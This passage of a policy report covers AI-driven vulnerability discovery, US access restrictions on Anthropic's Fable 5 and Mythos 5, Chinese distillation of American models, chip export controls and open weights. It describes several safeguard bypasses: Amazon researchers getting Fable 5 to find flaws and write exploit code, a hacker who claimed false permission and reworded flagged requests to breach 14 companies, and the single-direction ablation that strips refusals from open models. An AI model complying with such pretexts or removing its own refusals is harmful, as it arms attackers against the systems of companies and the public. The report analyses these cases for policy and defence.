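*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, gives a lower figure of 217 fixes, only 15 more than in early September. It counts the entries that Anthropic's public ledger marks as fixed. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the higher figure covers every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to Anthropic. He adds that neither figure includes what companies such as Microsoft and Cisco repaired in their own products. The public record therefore understates what the programme achieved, but it shows how slowly repairs reach open-source software, which companies and governments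 everywhere depend on.

Someone has to reproduce each reported problem, judge how serious it is and write a fix that doesn't break anything else. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. He found that 19 of the first 34 he examined were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six as minor, according to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. In October, Anthropic launched a free, opt-in scanner for open-source projects. It acknowledged in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it was short of people to check its findings. VulnCheck objects that the scanner moves the work of checking onto the maintainers.

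AI can write fixes too, but not yet reliably. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six complex, serious flaws. The models often blocked only some of the ways to exploit a flaw, or changed how the program behaved. The researchers still see a use for AI in writing fixes if skilled engineers supervise it closely.

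VulnCheck also reports that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, and treats this as a sign that the company exaggerated the danger. But a successful programme would produce the same result, because it aims to fix flaws before anyone exploits them.

### Washington cuts off foreign users

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few Glasswing partners. Amazon researchers then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

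Amazon and at least five other companies contacted senior officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. When that failed, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived. The order made no exception for allies or for Anthropic's foreign employees. Because Anthropic couldn't check nationalities in real time, it shut out every customer.

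Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding. The company argued that Amazon's technique worked only for a narrow kind of request and that models already on the market could find the same flaws. It later reported that every model it tried, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the one exploit. Anthropic was defending its own product, but Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read Amazon's report, agreed that the response was out of proportion. She said the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask.

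The order was still in force when the Five Eyes agencies urged organisations to defend themselves with AI. Access then returned in stages:

| Date in 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|
| 26 June | Washington cleared Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and agencies |
| 30 June | Washington lifted the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returned worldwide, while Mythos 5 stayed limited to American organisations |
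| By 10 September | ENISA could use Mythos 5 |
| 6 October | Anthropic opened a programme that gives vetted security professionals access to the newer Mythos 5.1 |

Fable 5 returned with a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often, including some from defenders.

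Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the American approach "volatile" and noted that the first organisations to regain Mythos 5 were all American. Meanwhile, Brussels kept negotiating. ENISA received access three months after Anthropic promised it, and Mythos 5.1 was still closed to the agency in September, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI* (2026). The American order can't explain the whole delay, because ENISA had not yet settled its terms when the order came.

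The order also did not restrict Anthropic's other models, so foreign partners that already had Mythos Preview should have been able to keep using it. But Cybersecurity News (2026) reported that the Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks its commitments or circumstances change. The government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

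### Should allies have to wait?

DW reported that the Trump administration feared military intelligence services in China, Russia and elsewhere would misuse the models. An official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above should go through the government first, so that the government could strengthen its own defences. This is a reasonable aim for a government that has to protect American networks. Every additional customer is another account that a spy could steal, and Washington would find it harder to vet a company in Madrid than one in Denver. A brief halt does limited damage if the model turns out to be safe, but a serious attack may be impossible to undo.

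The order was much harder to justify on the evidence that prompted it. If Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, Chinese and Russian hackers could already find them without an American account. A critic quoted in Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) argued that the controls restricted only organisations that badly needed to test their own systems. Delays abroad can hurt the United States too, because American companies have offices, suppliers and data in allied countries.

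Such limits also make Chinese models more attractive. A security team in Warsaw that could lose its American model on a Friday night has good reason to keep a downloaded copy of GLM-5.3, which nobody can switch off. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 in a similar way while containing an attack in July. It is hard to tell whether the June order changed many firms' choices, since low prices were already pushing them toward Chinese models. The risk of firms switching to them would grow if Washington cut off access repeatedly or for longer.

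Uren argues that governments should put their effort into defence because they can't win by keeping dangerous models from attackers. He describes a hacker, apparently a young man in Addis Ababa, who broke into at least 14 companies using Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He told the models he had permission to test the companies' security. They flagged only ten violations in more than 1,000 sessions, and he got round those flags by rewording his requests. A developer often can't distinguish a criminal from a professional tester without knowing who is asking.

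This is a good argument against relying on safeguards alone, but not against every limit on access. A limit that fails after five months can still help if defenders use that time to make repairs, though it helps much less if it also denies them access.

### Five months and three delays

A simple calculation shows how quickly an ally can use up the head start:

$$\text{time to spare} = L - (a + w + i)$$

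Here $L$ is the capability lag, $a$ is the delay before the ally gets the closed model, $w$ is the time to write a fix, and $i$ is the time to install it. Suppose, for illustration, that the lag is five months and each of the three delays is two months. The time to spare is $5 - 6 = -1$, so the defenders finish one month late. During that month, an attacker with the new open-weight model can exploit flaws that the ally has found but not yet repaired.

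The table changes one number at a time:

| Change | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 − (2 + 2 + 2) | 1 month late |
| The ally gets access immediately | 5 − (0 + 2 + 2) | 1 month to spare |
| Fixes take half as long to write | 5 − (2 + 1 + 2) | Just in time |
| Fixes take half as long to install | 5 − (2 + 2 + 1) | Just in time |
| The lag grows by a month | 6 − (2 + 2 + 2) | Just in time |
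| The lag shrinks by a month | 4 − (2 + 2 + 2) | 2 months late |

Immediate access helps most in this example because governments and developers could remove the whole access delay by agreeing terms before a model comes out, while writing and installing fixes will always take some time. A month saved at any stage helps equally, so if installation took four months instead of two, halving it would help as much as immediate access.

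The real delays can be longer. ENISA got Mythos 5 five months after Glasswing's first partners got Mythos Preview, and by then anyone could download GLM-5.3. Anthropic reported in May that maintainers took two weeks on average to fix a serious bug found with Mythos Preview, but that average can only include fixed bugs, and maintainers had fixed 75 of 530 by then. The credit-rating agency Moody's found that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch, according to the magazine that published Poireault's article.

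The best policy also depends on the software. For a program like Windows, the ally doesn't need its own access, because Microsoft can search the code for flaws and write the fixes. The ally's main job is to install them quickly. Early access matters more for a bank's own code, because no foreign company is likely to search it. Banks and other businesses can repair their own code without waiting for volunteers. Anthropic says companies used one of its publicly available models to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

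The formula treats each flaw separately, but a maintainer with 45 reports has to deal with them one after another. A published fix can help attackers, who compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. Installing fixes quickly therefore matters even when defenders are ahead of schedule.

### Sharing information about attacks

Some attackers will get in anyway, and a quick warning from the first victim can protect others. National response teams exchange indicators, which are traces such as an attacker's internet addresses or the hashes of malicious files. They often share these in a common format, such as STIX, that security software can read automatically. EU law requires operators of essential services to give a first warning within 24 hours of learning about a serious incident. If the incident affects other member states, the national authorities must inform them and ENISA.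 The Five Eyes agencies share classified findings with one another. Japan and South Korea are in neither the EU nor the Five Eyes, so they depend on separate arrangements.

Indicators work best when attackers reuse the same servers and files. An AI agent can write new code for each target, so a file hash from one bank may be useless to the next. The agent program and the way it works through a network may change less often. CrowdStrike found ARTEX both in the South Korean breaches and in a separate espionage campaign. A useful report would therefore identify which agent program and model the attacker used, whose computers ran the model, and how the attacker got past any safeguards.

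Investigators often can't find all of this out. The developer of a closed model has records that may reveal other victims, but if the attacker runs a private copy of an open model, the developer has no such records. Investigators learned so much in South Korea and in the Addis Ababa case because the hackers had left their files on servers that others could access. A more careful attacker would leave less behind. If the attacker used a rented computer, the cloud company may have useful records, but it might be in another country and might delete them before a formal request arrives. Allies could agree in advance on a fast way to have such records preserved.

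Information from American developers also reaches Washington first. To end the June dispute, Anthropic promised to give the US government early copies of its threat reports and prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and to take part in a federal clearinghouse for software flaws. The announcement contains no similar promises to allied governments, so they will have to negotiate their own agreements or rely on American agencies to pass the information on.

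Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating jailbreaks by how much ability they add, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easy they are to use and how easy they are to find. The scale might give Washington and its allies an agreed basis for deciding when a jailbreak justifies cutting off a model. It would be less useful for open-weight models, because anyone with some skill can remove their safeguards.

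Security companies can be faster than governments. CrowdStrike published its findings a week after the South Korean breaches came to light, and any bank could read them. But a company can choose to tell only its customers, and governments often hold back a report to protect a victim or a secret source. Allied response teams could still send one another a short notice within a day, listing the agent program, the model, the host if known and the flaw the attacker used. The notice would not need to name the victim for a bank in Prague to check its own systems.

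## Limiting distillation and access to chips

The longer open-weight models take to catch up, the more time defenders have to repair flaws. Governments can help defenders by slowing down the next Chinese model as well as by speeding up repairs. The US government has tried to stop Chinese developers from training on American models' answers and from getting advanced chips. These efforts depend on factories, data centres and cloud companies, many of which are in other countries.

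### How a model learns from another's answers

Suppose a developer wants its model to get better at timetables. It writes thousands of questions such as "A train leaves at 14:40 and takes 95 minutes. When does it arrive?" and sends them to a stronger model, the teacher. The teacher answers that 95 minutes is an hour and 35 minutes, so the train arrives at 16:15. The developer discards the wrong answers and trains its own model, the student, to answer the remaining questions in the teacher's words.

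If $x$ is the question and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ are the words of the teacher's answer, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where $p$ is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next word. If the student gives "16:15" a probability of 0.1, that word adds 2.3 to the total. Once training has raised the probability to 0.8, it adds only 0.2. The teacher's answer includes the working, so the student also picks up a method that it can use for other trains.

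Distillation projects can be small. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes one in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1. They translated the answers with another OpenAI model and used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. A former Alibaba engineer said the method appeals to developers short of computing power because they can reuse one expensive query many times.

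### Ordinary use and broken terms

Distillation is legal and very common. Wildeford notes in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that American companies use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, and that Google Cloud and OpenAI offer it to customers as a service. If a model has an MIT licence, as R1 does, training on its answers breaks no terms.

Closed models come with stricter conditions. OpenAI's terms restrict using its models' answers to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's restrict doing so without its permission. Under OpenAI's terms, an insurer in Milan could probably use GPT's answers to train a small model that sorts claims, but a company probably could not use them to train a rival chatbot.

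Breaking a provider's terms is a contract matter, but some developers have allegedly also lied to get access. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) argues that Washington should punish industrial-scale fraud but not distillation itself. He adds that a ban would be unenforceable because any customer can turn a model's answers into training data.

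### The September advisory

On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the companies had extracted billions of tokens in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development work and made these allegations:

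| Company | Period | Teachers | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models | Reasoning, legal and agent skills for R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot | Since at least mid-2025 | Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models | Coding and mathematics, including for Kimi K2 and K3 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude models and GPT-5 | Coding and customer service for Qwen |
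| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude and Gemini models | Reasoning and coding for M2 |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude and GPT-5 models | Coding and agent skills for Step 4 |
| Z.ai | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus | Reasoning |

The companies allegedly hid their identities and locations behind resellers and spread requests across many accounts and providers so that no single provider saw the whole pattern.

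The agencies also wrote that the Chinese government was probably aware of all this. That is a much weaker charge than control, and SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the agencies offered no direct evidence of state direction.

### Dates that do not fit

The agencies name twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly used to train R1 and V3. V3 came out in December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. At least eight of the twelve came out after both. DeepSeek kept using the names R1 and V3 for updated versions, which could account for most of them:

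| American model | Release | Earliest DeepSeek version that could plausibly have used it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | V3-0324, March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | Spring 2025 | R1-0528, May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 | V3.1-Terminus, September 2025 |
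| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Late September 2025 | V3.2, December 2025 |

Even this reading conflicts with the agencies' dates. They say the campaign for R1 and V3 ran until mid-2025, before Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 existed. The agencies may have merged evidence from several periods or got the end date wrong.

None of the eight could have contributed to the version of R1 that shook investors in January 2025. The only listed models that could have are GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps two smaller GPT-4 versions, none of which is a reasoning model. OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of extracting the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's reasoning models, but o1 isn't on the list. The advisory is therefore poor evidence that DeepSeek copied the reasoning ability that made R1 famous, though it may be right about the later versions.

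Moonshot also had little time to use Fable 5 for Kimi K3, as it is alleged to have done. Fable 5 was open to the public for three days in June 2026, went offline, and returned on 1 July. Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July. Less than three weeks of access might be enough to refine a model but hardly enough to build one. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3 as a teacher model. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has said that Moonshot built a sophisticated platform to copy Fable. That could be true even if most of Fable's answers came too late to be used for K3.

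### China's reply

China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless the next day. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, reports that the ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and accused Washington of a double standard. The ministry promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

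The ministry is right that the technique is ordinary, but this doesn't answer the charge about fraudulent accounts. Chinese officials had been more flexible in private. When American officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July, their counterparts said they were open to acting where the conduct amounted to theft of intellectual property, AsiaOne reports. They made no concrete commitments.

The Global Times also complained that the agencies had published no evidence. The agencies published unusually specific claims, but not the account records that would let outsiders check them. But publishing those records could teach distillers how to avoid detection.

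### How much distillation contributes

An American official familiar with the Chengdu talks said Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people who know Chinese developers' work told Reuters it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Drawing on Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026, the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* calls distillation "essential" to the rise of Chinese models. Such papers show that many researchers use the technique, but they don't show how much worse the leading models would be without it.

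How much distillation helps depends partly on how developers train a model. They first train it on trillions of words of general text, then on worked examples, and finally by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. Distilled answers mostly serve as worked examples. Lambert argues that their share of the final performance has fallen as developers have put more effort into reinforcement learning. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, explains that another model's answers are of little use in reinforcement learning because it relies on the model's own attempts.

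DeepSeek's experimental R1-Zero supports them, because it learned to reason without worked examples. But its base model had learned from web text that may have included other models' answers, so R1-Zero was not a perfectly clean test.

The alleged campaigns vary widely in scale. Anthropic's February figures were about 150,000 exchanges for DeepSeek, 3.4 million for Moonshot and 13 million for MiniMax. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, also by Lambert, assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together. Lambert compares this with the 20 billion tokens of worked examples used for Olmo 3, an open American model, and concludes that this much data could meaningfully improve a model. On the same assumption, DeepSeek got at most 4 billion tokens, which Lambert considers negligible. These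 figures cover only what one provider detected, so the real totals could be much higher.

Lambert worked on Olmo 3, and Beren writes that his company, Zyphra, trains on other models' answers too. Both have reason to defend the practice, as American AI companies have reason to blame it for their rivals' success.

The best evidence that distillation matters is a delay at Z.ai after distillation became harder. The company had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date. A person familiar with the matter blamed this partly on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This is one unnamed person's account of one model, and it suggests that distillation saves Chinese developers time, not that they couldn't manage without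 it.

Fedasiuk likewise expects that stopping distillation would slow Chinese progress without ending it. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback that would hurt independent developers most, because large technology companies have plenty of their own data. Chinese developers could also pay experts to write worked examples, as American developers do, though Beren notes that this is slower and far more expensive.

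The advisory's claim that distillation is the core of Chinese progress therefore goes beyond the public evidence. Distillation seems more likely to shorten China's lag by some months. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, so shortening the lag by even a few months would make a noticeable difference to defenders.

### Making distillation harder

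The three agencies advise American AI companies to watch for suspicious patterns, such as a new account that immediately uses its full allowance. They also suggest subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers and sharing information among model developers, cloud platforms and resellers.

A provider that suspects a customer of distillation might give it shallower reasoning without telling it, since a distiller who noticed would try another route. This could harm legitimate customers suspected by mistake. For example, a bank that searches its code for flaws every night also sends thousands of similar requests, and it might not realise that its results had got worse. The agencies say providers should tell safety researchers and outside testers about such changes. Providers could do the same for banks and hospitals whose identities they have verified.

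Cutting off access to American models would also leave Chinese developers with other models to distil from. CNAS (2026) warns that once one Chinese developer has acquired an ability, others can freely distil it from that developer's models. The advisory lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b among the models Moonshot distilled from, and anyone can download that model and run it without an account. Interconnects concludes that fully preventing distillation seems almost impossible and that restricting chip sales would have far more effect.

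Allies could still help providers find fraudulent accounts. An intermediary might register in one allied country, pay through a bank in another and send requests through a cloud company in a third, leaving part of the evidence in each country. The agencies call for sharing information with allies but do not explain how it would work, and no allied agency joined them in issuing the advisory. Five months earlier, CISA had joined partners in Britain, Germany, Japan and other countries to warn about Chinese hackers' use of hijacked home devices, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices* (2026). The same agencies could probably handle warnings about distillation, although their governments might first ask what their own companies would gain from protecting OpenAI and Anthropic.

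### Controls have to act before publication

An export licence can't bring back a file that people have already copied, but training the next model takes a great many chips. If training requires $C$ calculations and a developer has $n$ chips that each perform $s$ calculations per second, the time needed is

$$T = \frac{C}{n \times s}$$

Training DeepSeek's V3 took roughly $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ calculations. 2,000 chips that each perform $4 \times 10^{14}$ calculations a second would take about 48 days to do this, and 1,000 chips would take about 95. Developers also need chips for failed experiments, reinforcement learning and serving customers, so a shortage slows that work too.

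Distillation partly makes up for a shortage of chips, because the owner of the teacher model has already paid for the computing behind each answer, though developers still need chips to train the student model. Interconnects argues that Chinese developers can get access to a closed model far more easily than they can smuggle in tens of thousands of chips. Governments that restrict chips but not distillation make distillation more attractive.

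Chip controls also do little to restrict models already in use. *Two Loops* (2026), from the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, notes that the controls mainly target frontier training. Chinese factories can run existing open models on modest hardware and collect industrial data that helps improve later models.

### The rule on rented chips

Chinese companies avoided the limits on chip exports by renting Nvidia chips in other countries' data centres. The US Commerce Department's export control office said the rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 was meant to stop companies from using remote access to get around existing restrictions (BIS, 2026).

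Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. The requirement applies worldwide, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also applies if a data centre's owner starts serving such customers after buying the chips.

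The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or roughly 15,800 units. A data centre could therefore provide Chinese companies with about 760 H100s before it needed a licence. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 chips of similar speed to train V3. Linked data centres count together towards the limit, so an operator can't stay below it just by dividing one cluster among several buildings.

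Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence, so the effects have barely begun. People familiar with Moonshot's plans told Reuters that if the company loses all its overseas computing power, it expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more. Z.ai's GLM-5.5, already late, could slip to the first quarter of 2027 or beyond.

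Doubling the time between a developer's releases would less than double the average lag. Suppose a model is four months behind closed models at release. If its successor arrives six months later, people who rely on that developer are between four and ten months behind in the meantime, or seven on average. If the successor takes a year, the average is ten. This gives defenders three more months, but only if no other Chinese developer releases a better model first.

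Shortages also push developers to use chips more efficiently. On 23 November, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on a model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times as large.

### Where Washington needs others

American law reaches a long way, because advanced chips nearly always contain American technology or depend on it. But much of the supply chain is elsewhere:

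| What a government can limit | Who has to take part | When Chinese developers would feel it |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking tools | The United States, the Netherlands and Japan | Over years, as Chinese factories fall behind |
| Finished chips and memory | The United States, Taiwan and South Korea | Within months, as developers try to expand |
| Rented computing power | Countries with large data centres, cloud companies and resellers | Within weeks of losing access |
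| Published weights | Nobody can recall them | Never |

ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the smallest features on the most advanced chips. The Dutch government has never allowed it to sell them to China. Japanese companies such as Tokyo Electron make other essential equipment. When the United States restricted its own toolmakers' sales to China in October 2022, Chinese factories could still buy many comparable machines from Japan and the Netherlands. Both countries introduced their own controls in 2023 after talks with Washington.

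A toolmaker's government also keeps some influence after a sale, because a lithography machine needs spare parts and trained engineers to keep working. Downloaded model weights can be used without any further support from their developer.

Limiting access to rented computing depends on more countries, including several outside the alliance. The November rule added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil because companies might divert them. The Business Times mentions a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix had run Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. An American official reading the export papers might see only a Malaysian buyer. Local authorities can more easily inspect the building and find out who pays for the computers, and cloud companies can check who ultimately owns each customer.

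### What one permissive country can undo

Suppose a Chinese developer wants to rent 10,000 chips, and five countries each have 4,000 available. If one or two countries refuse, the developer can still rent all 10,000 from the others. If three refuse, it gets 8,000, and if four refuse, it gets 4,000. But the fifth country then has a customer willing to pay for 6,000 more. If that country can get the chips and builds the extra capacity, the developer trains its model anyway and the other four have lost business.

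The American rule reduces this risk because it applies to the chip wherever it is sold from, so the fifth country's supplier would need a licence too. The risk returns if that country ignores violations or if buyers can get good enough chips elsewhere. Controls on tools face the same risk. If Japan relaxed its controls on a machine that only Japanese and American companies make, the American controls on it would do little except reduce American sales.

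Coordination among allies is patchy. The 2023 controls on chipmaking tools came from talks among three governments, which then wrote separate national rules. The Wassenaar Arrangement, the main international forum for controls on sensitive technology, has more than 40 members and decides by consensus, so Russia, which is a member, can block decisions. Allies objected to the Biden administration's January 2025 plan for worldwide chip licences, and the Trump administration dropped it that May. A smaller group of countries that make tools, chips and memory or host large data centres could agree on common limits and share the names of suspicious buyers without waiting for everyone else.

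### What allies stand to lose

In the first half of 2024, China bought about half, by value, of the chipmaking machines that the Dutch company ASML sold. Most were older types that export controls still allowed. Tighter controls would reduce Dutch exports far more than those of most allies, but all the allies would share any gain in security.

Data centre owners lose customers too. The Business Times reports that Asian operators have started looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones. The rental price of Nvidia's B300 chip fell 7% between the end of October and late November, and a drop in Chinese demand could be one reason.

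The November rule also treats American companies better than allied ones. It exempts qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States from the licence requirement in the five newly restricted countries, as long as the supplier reports the transactions. A Japanese or French cloud company building a data centre in Johor would need a licence for the same chips. Allied governments may find it harder to defend the controls at home if American competitors appear to benefit.

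Beijing has shown that it can retaliate. In July 2023, days after the Dutch government published its export controls on chipmaking tools, China announced that it would require licences to export gallium and germanium, metals that chipmakers need and get mostly from China. In autumn 2025, the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips based in Nijmegen. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and European carmakers warned that they might have to stop production. The Dutch government suspended its order in November.

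That dispute did not involve AI models, but ministers in The Hague or Tokyo have to expect similar pressure after tightening controls on tools. Allies could reduce it by building shared stocks of critical materials and introducing new controls on the same day, so that Beijing would have to retaliate against all of them or none. The countries that sell most to China would probably still ask the others to cover part of their losses.

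## Openness against security, and the building of allied open models

Controls on chips and distillation may delay the next Chinese model, but they don't give the Rotterdam accountants any more models to choose from. Allied countries could widen that choice by publishing strong open-weight models of their own. Attackers could download those models too, so governments first have to decide how much openness they can accept.

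### The July letter

In July 2026, while American officials were reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models, 25 companies and other organisations signed a letter defending open weights. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is dated 24 July and has these signatories:

| Main activity | First signatories |
|---|---|
| Developing AI models | Arcee AI, Black Forest Labs, Meta, Mistral, Reflection |
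| Selling chips, computers or cloud services | Dell, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia |
| Making software and online services | Box, CrowdStrike, Mozilla, Palantir, Perplexity, Replit, ServiceNow, Telnyx |
| Investing in start-ups | Andreessen Horowitz, Emergence Capital, Y Combinator |
| Sharing or ranking models, or supporting open-source software | Arena, Hugging Face, the Linux Foundation |
| Other | American Innovators Network, Mariana Minerals |

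A later copy, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has a much longer list of signatories that includes Amazon, Google, OpenAI, the German companies SAP and Siemens, Canada's Cohere and Japan's Sakana AI, but Anthropic did not sign.

Many of the signatories would profit from wider use of open weights. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and Amazon and Microsoft rent out the computers that models run on. But good evidence supports several of their arguments.

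One argument for open weights is that they let an organisation use a cheap model for routine work and pay for a frontier model only when it needs one. Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, told Fortune (2026) that companies were already doing this. Uber said it had spent its entire 2026 AI budget in four months.

The signatories also argue that open weights give customers more control and keep a few suppliers from dominating the market. Three providers handle about 88% of American businesses' AI use through programming interfaces, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026), whose author works for Reflection. If several hosts offer the same weights, a customer can switch hosts without changing models. A customer that runs its own copy doesn't need a host and can keep its data private.

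Open weights also benefit researchers. CrowdStrike's study of R1's refusals and Clarke and colleagues' backdoor experiments both relied on access to the weights. Outsiders can't do such experiments on a closed model unless its developer lets them.

The signatories' boldest claim is that openness may be one of the best ways to achieve security, because more people can find faults and build defences. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) makes the more modest claim that open models aren't inherently less secure than closed ones.

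### Once the weights are out

The signatories concede that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that altered versions are hard to trace. Critics see this as the central problem. *Beyond the binary*, a report from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, warns that people may discover a dangerous ability only after a model is in use.

A model's trained refusals are also easy to remove. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open-weight models. As a model reads a prompt, it represents the text internally as a long list of numbers, $h$. The researchers found that in each model, the lists for harmful and harmless requests differed along a particular direction, $r$. They then removed that part of the representation:

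$$h' = h - (h \cdot r)\,r$$

where $r$ has length 1. The models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests and lost little of their other ability. This change needs no retraining. Even users with no bad intentions can weaken safeguards by accident when they train a model on their own data, as the Centre for Future Generations points out, and standard tests often miss the damage.

Dario Amodei replied to the letter for Anthropic within days. He agreed with much of it and opposed a ban, because law-abiding American businesses are not the people most likely to misuse a model. But he thought wide access was at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. His main example was biology, where a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while a defence would take years to deliver. He wants mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or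 closed.

Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute goes further, urging the Trump administration to consider banning Chinese open-weight models and imposing sanctions for illicit distillation.

### Facts and values

Suppose that a model is worth $b$ a month to its users, and that there is a chance $q$ that releasing it would cause some great harm, $H$, that would not otherwise happen. A safety test would delay the release by $m$ months and would catch the danger with probability $d$. The delay is worth it if

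$$d \times q \times H > b \times m$$

If the model is worth €50 million a month, a one-month delay for testing would cost €50 million. With a 1% chance of harm and a test that would catch half of such dangers, the delay pays off if the harm would exceed €10 billion.

The benefit to users, the chance of harm and the quality of the test are questions of fact. Amodei and the letter's signatories disagree mainly about the chance of harm. Experiments could narrow that disagreement, at least for hacking.

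How people weigh the harm depends partly on their values. Some would give up a great deal of ordinary benefit to avoid a small chance of a pandemic. Others worry more about a few companies and one government deciding who may use the best models, a harm that is hard to quantify.

The two sides also disagree about how much evidence is needed to justify a restriction. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while the Centre for Future Generations thinks waiting for clear evidence could be a serious mistake. The signatories' standard makes more sense for hacking, where governments can learn from early break-ins. It is a poor standard for pandemic viruses, because the first demonstrated harm could be a pandemic.

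### Ergo, Mistral Large 4 and their Chinese rivals

On 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee found that the United States had no open-weight model to match the Chinese ones on price and performance. Amazon (2026) released Ergo eleven days later. These are some of the scores it published:

| Model | AutomationBench-AA (office work) | DeepSWE (coding) | Amazon's private coding test |
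|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro | 73.3 | 77.9 | 58.6 |
| Amazon's Ergo | 70.0 | 74.2 | 65.4 |
| Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | 62.2 | 69.5 | 44.3 |
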